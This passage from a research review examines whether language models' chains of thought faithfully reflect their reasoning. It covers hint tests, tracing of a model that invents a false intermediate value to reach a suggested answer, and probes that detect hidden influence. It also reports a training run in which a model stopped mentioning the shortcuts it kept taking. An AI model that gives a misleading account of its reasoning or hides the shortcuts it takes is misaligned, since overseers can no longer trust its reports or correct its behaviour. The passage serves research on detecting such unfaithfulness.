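That is plausible, but a chain can also carry an answer by stating it, and a second run might copy that answer, as Garcia's smaller models did. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, however, most chains that hid the professor's hint weren't needed for the answer. When they replaced these chains with three dots, 20 to 40 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's answers changed, and generally fewer than 20 percent of the other models' answers did. This suggests that most of these chains belong in the lower right cell, though the model could still reread the hint in the prompt.

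They also argue that many omissions result from limited space, because the chance that at least one of several chains mentions the hint rises with the number of chains. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, that chance reached about 90 percent with 16 chains. This is weak support, because if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would still produce at least one mention 89 percent of the time, yet a person reading a single chain would usually be misled.

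Timing tests and omission tests may also find unfaithfulness on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a chain of thought mostly when the model held a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful explanations were more likely when the belief was weak, plausibly because hints sway a model more when it is unsure. If this pattern holds generally, a researcher who looks for early answers would mostly examine questions where hidden hints have little effect.

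### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model had built its reasoning around a hint. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate this cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4.

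The researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the 0.8. They found that the model had worked out what the cosine would have to be from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes Claude as choosing the final number first and then finding steps that lead to it. The true cosine is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. In the running example, the equivalent would be to subtract 5 from the professor's 117 and write that 17 times 6 is 112.

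This is more direct evidence than a hint test provides, because it shows how the hint produced a particular false step. It also shows why a simple timing test would work poorly here. The 4 was in the prompt, so a probe would find it before the chain began, whether the model went on to use it or check it. The more revealing fact is that the intermediate value was derived from the final one. The model could do that backward calculation just before writing 0.8, so a probe would find 0.8 only about one token early.

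The researchers traced individual prompts and followed up with a prompting experiment. Because the tracing covers individual cases, it doesn't measure how often reasoning is unfaithful. The researchers left open whether the method could be automated or could reliably separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

### Detecting the influence before the chain

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict from hidden states whether a hint would change the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, first without a hint and then with a hint for each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, or an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply. They sorted the responses into three groups:

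- Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option.
- Aligned: the model chose the hinted option with or without the hint.
- Resistant: the model kept its original answer, which was not the hinted one.

Switches to other options were uncommon, so the hint probably caused most of the switches in the first group. For the first two types of hint, the researchers also removed chains containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", leaving cases where the text did not openly mention the cue.

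Before the chain began, a nonlinear probe separated motivated responses from the other two groups with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, benchmark and hint. At that point, it separated motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain. At the end of the chain, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama. A stronger language model reading the chain might have narrowed the difference.

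The early probe doesn't establish Mirtaheri and Belkin's suggestion that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then justify it. A response counts as aligned if the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway, and as motivated if it doesn't, so a probe that could decode both the hint and the model's own inclination would only have to compare them. The nonlinear probe's advantage over a linear one was most visible before the chain, as one would expect if the probe was computing part of that comparison. The harder task is better evidence of an early tendency to give in to the hint, because there the probe also has to distinguish motivated responses from resistant ones. But models may give in more often on difficult questions, so a classifier given only the prompt would be a useful baseline.

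They also tracked how well a probe could recover which option the hint had named. In Qwen3-8B, on exam questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 99 percent at the start of the chain, fell close to the chance rate of 25 percent in the middle, and rose to 95 percent near the end. The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising because the model had just read the hint. The late rise suggests that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer.

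A researcher who probed only the middle of the chain would have concluded that the hint had disappeared. The probes could recover it at the end even when the final answer went against it, so finding it there doesn't show that the model followed it. Hints therefore complicate timing tests whether or not the probes detect them, and Mirtaheri and Belkin say it remains open whether the features their probes detect play any causal role.

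Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked an internal signal for safety concerns as Qwen3-4B reasoned about requests to a music assistant. They could track it whether or not the text mentioned safety. When they inserted a flawed step halfway through each chain, the signal shifted for many steps in hard cases and only briefly in easy ones. They had defined hard cases as those where flawed steps damaged the model's decisions, so a larger internal change was partly to be expected. Researchers could use the same technique to track an unmentioned hint from step to step.

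### Comparing the hidden states with the text

VERITAS, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to combine the two approaches. It uses the Jacobian lens to express hidden states in terms of words, and tracks those states through the layers and through five equal stretches of the chain. The researchers took pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each layer and stretch. They then found the words that best matched each difference. Faithful chains were more strongly associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

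For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly the hidden states match these words, where the matches occur, and whether they keep changing in the same direction from one layer or stretch to the next. A linear classifier then predicts whether the chain is faithful.

They tested it on two benchmarks that define faithfulness differently. In BonaFide, a misleading hint has changed the answer, and a chain counts as faithful if it admits this. Of the 1,016 chains, 889 did not admit it. For the other benchmark, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether each chain really supported its answer. The unfaithful category includes post hoc reasoning and chains whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the answer.

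The table gives balanced accuracy for detectors based on Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Omitted hints (BonaFide) | Algebra | Logic | Common misconceptions | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answering partway through | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.505 |
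| Tracing the answer through the chain | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.545 |
| Probe at the chain's last token | 0.819 | 0.730 | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.517 |
| VERITAS | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.719 | 0.768 | 0.641 |

The first two rows are the closest to a direct comparison between timing and other tests. Forced answering was barely better than guessing at identifying chains that omitted a hint, and with Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.522. It agreed much better with the experts on logic and on common misconceptions. This difference is expected from the two-by-two table, because an early answer tells us little about whether the chain will mention what caused it, while the experts were partly looking for post hoc reasoning. However, the experts had only the chain to judge from, and it is hard to tell from text whether the answer came first.

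Wang and colleagues obtained hidden states by feeding finished chains to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, but other models wrote most of those chains (ten models in BonaFide's case). The readings therefore mostly show how one model processes another's reasoning, and can't be used to tell when the original model settled on its answer. A timing test on the models that wrote the chains might agree better or worse with the labels.

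The same limitation affects the high scores on BonaFide. Its labels depend on whether the text acknowledges the hint, and the hidden states come from a model that has just processed that text. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the acknowledgment, without detecting any mismatch between text and computation. VERITAS's results are more impressive on the expert labels, where it beat the other methods on all four sets of questions, but its score of 0.641 on biomedical questions is still weak.

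Wang and colleagues compared the internal readings with the written text. On the questions about misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths in faithful chains, especially near the end. But the classifier's features come only from the hidden states, so its accuracy doesn't test that comparison. Nobody seems to have measured how far the text lags behind the computation in a set of chains and then checked whether the lag predicts hidden hints in the same model.

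### When training changes what models mention

Hint tests depend on what a model writes, and training can change that without changing what the model does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the drop in mentions does not show how much its behaviour changed. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning.

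Someone who counted only the mentions would have overestimated any improvement in the model's behaviour. Training can also have the opposite effect. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that taught models to admit such influences and cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 percent, although Zaman and Srivastava note that the method's tests closely resembled its training data.

Internal measurements may be harder to distort in this way, because a penalty on the text does not directly reward a model for hiding information from a probe. But training with that penalty still changes the weights that produce the hidden states, so researchers would have to check that a probe trained beforehand still works afterward.
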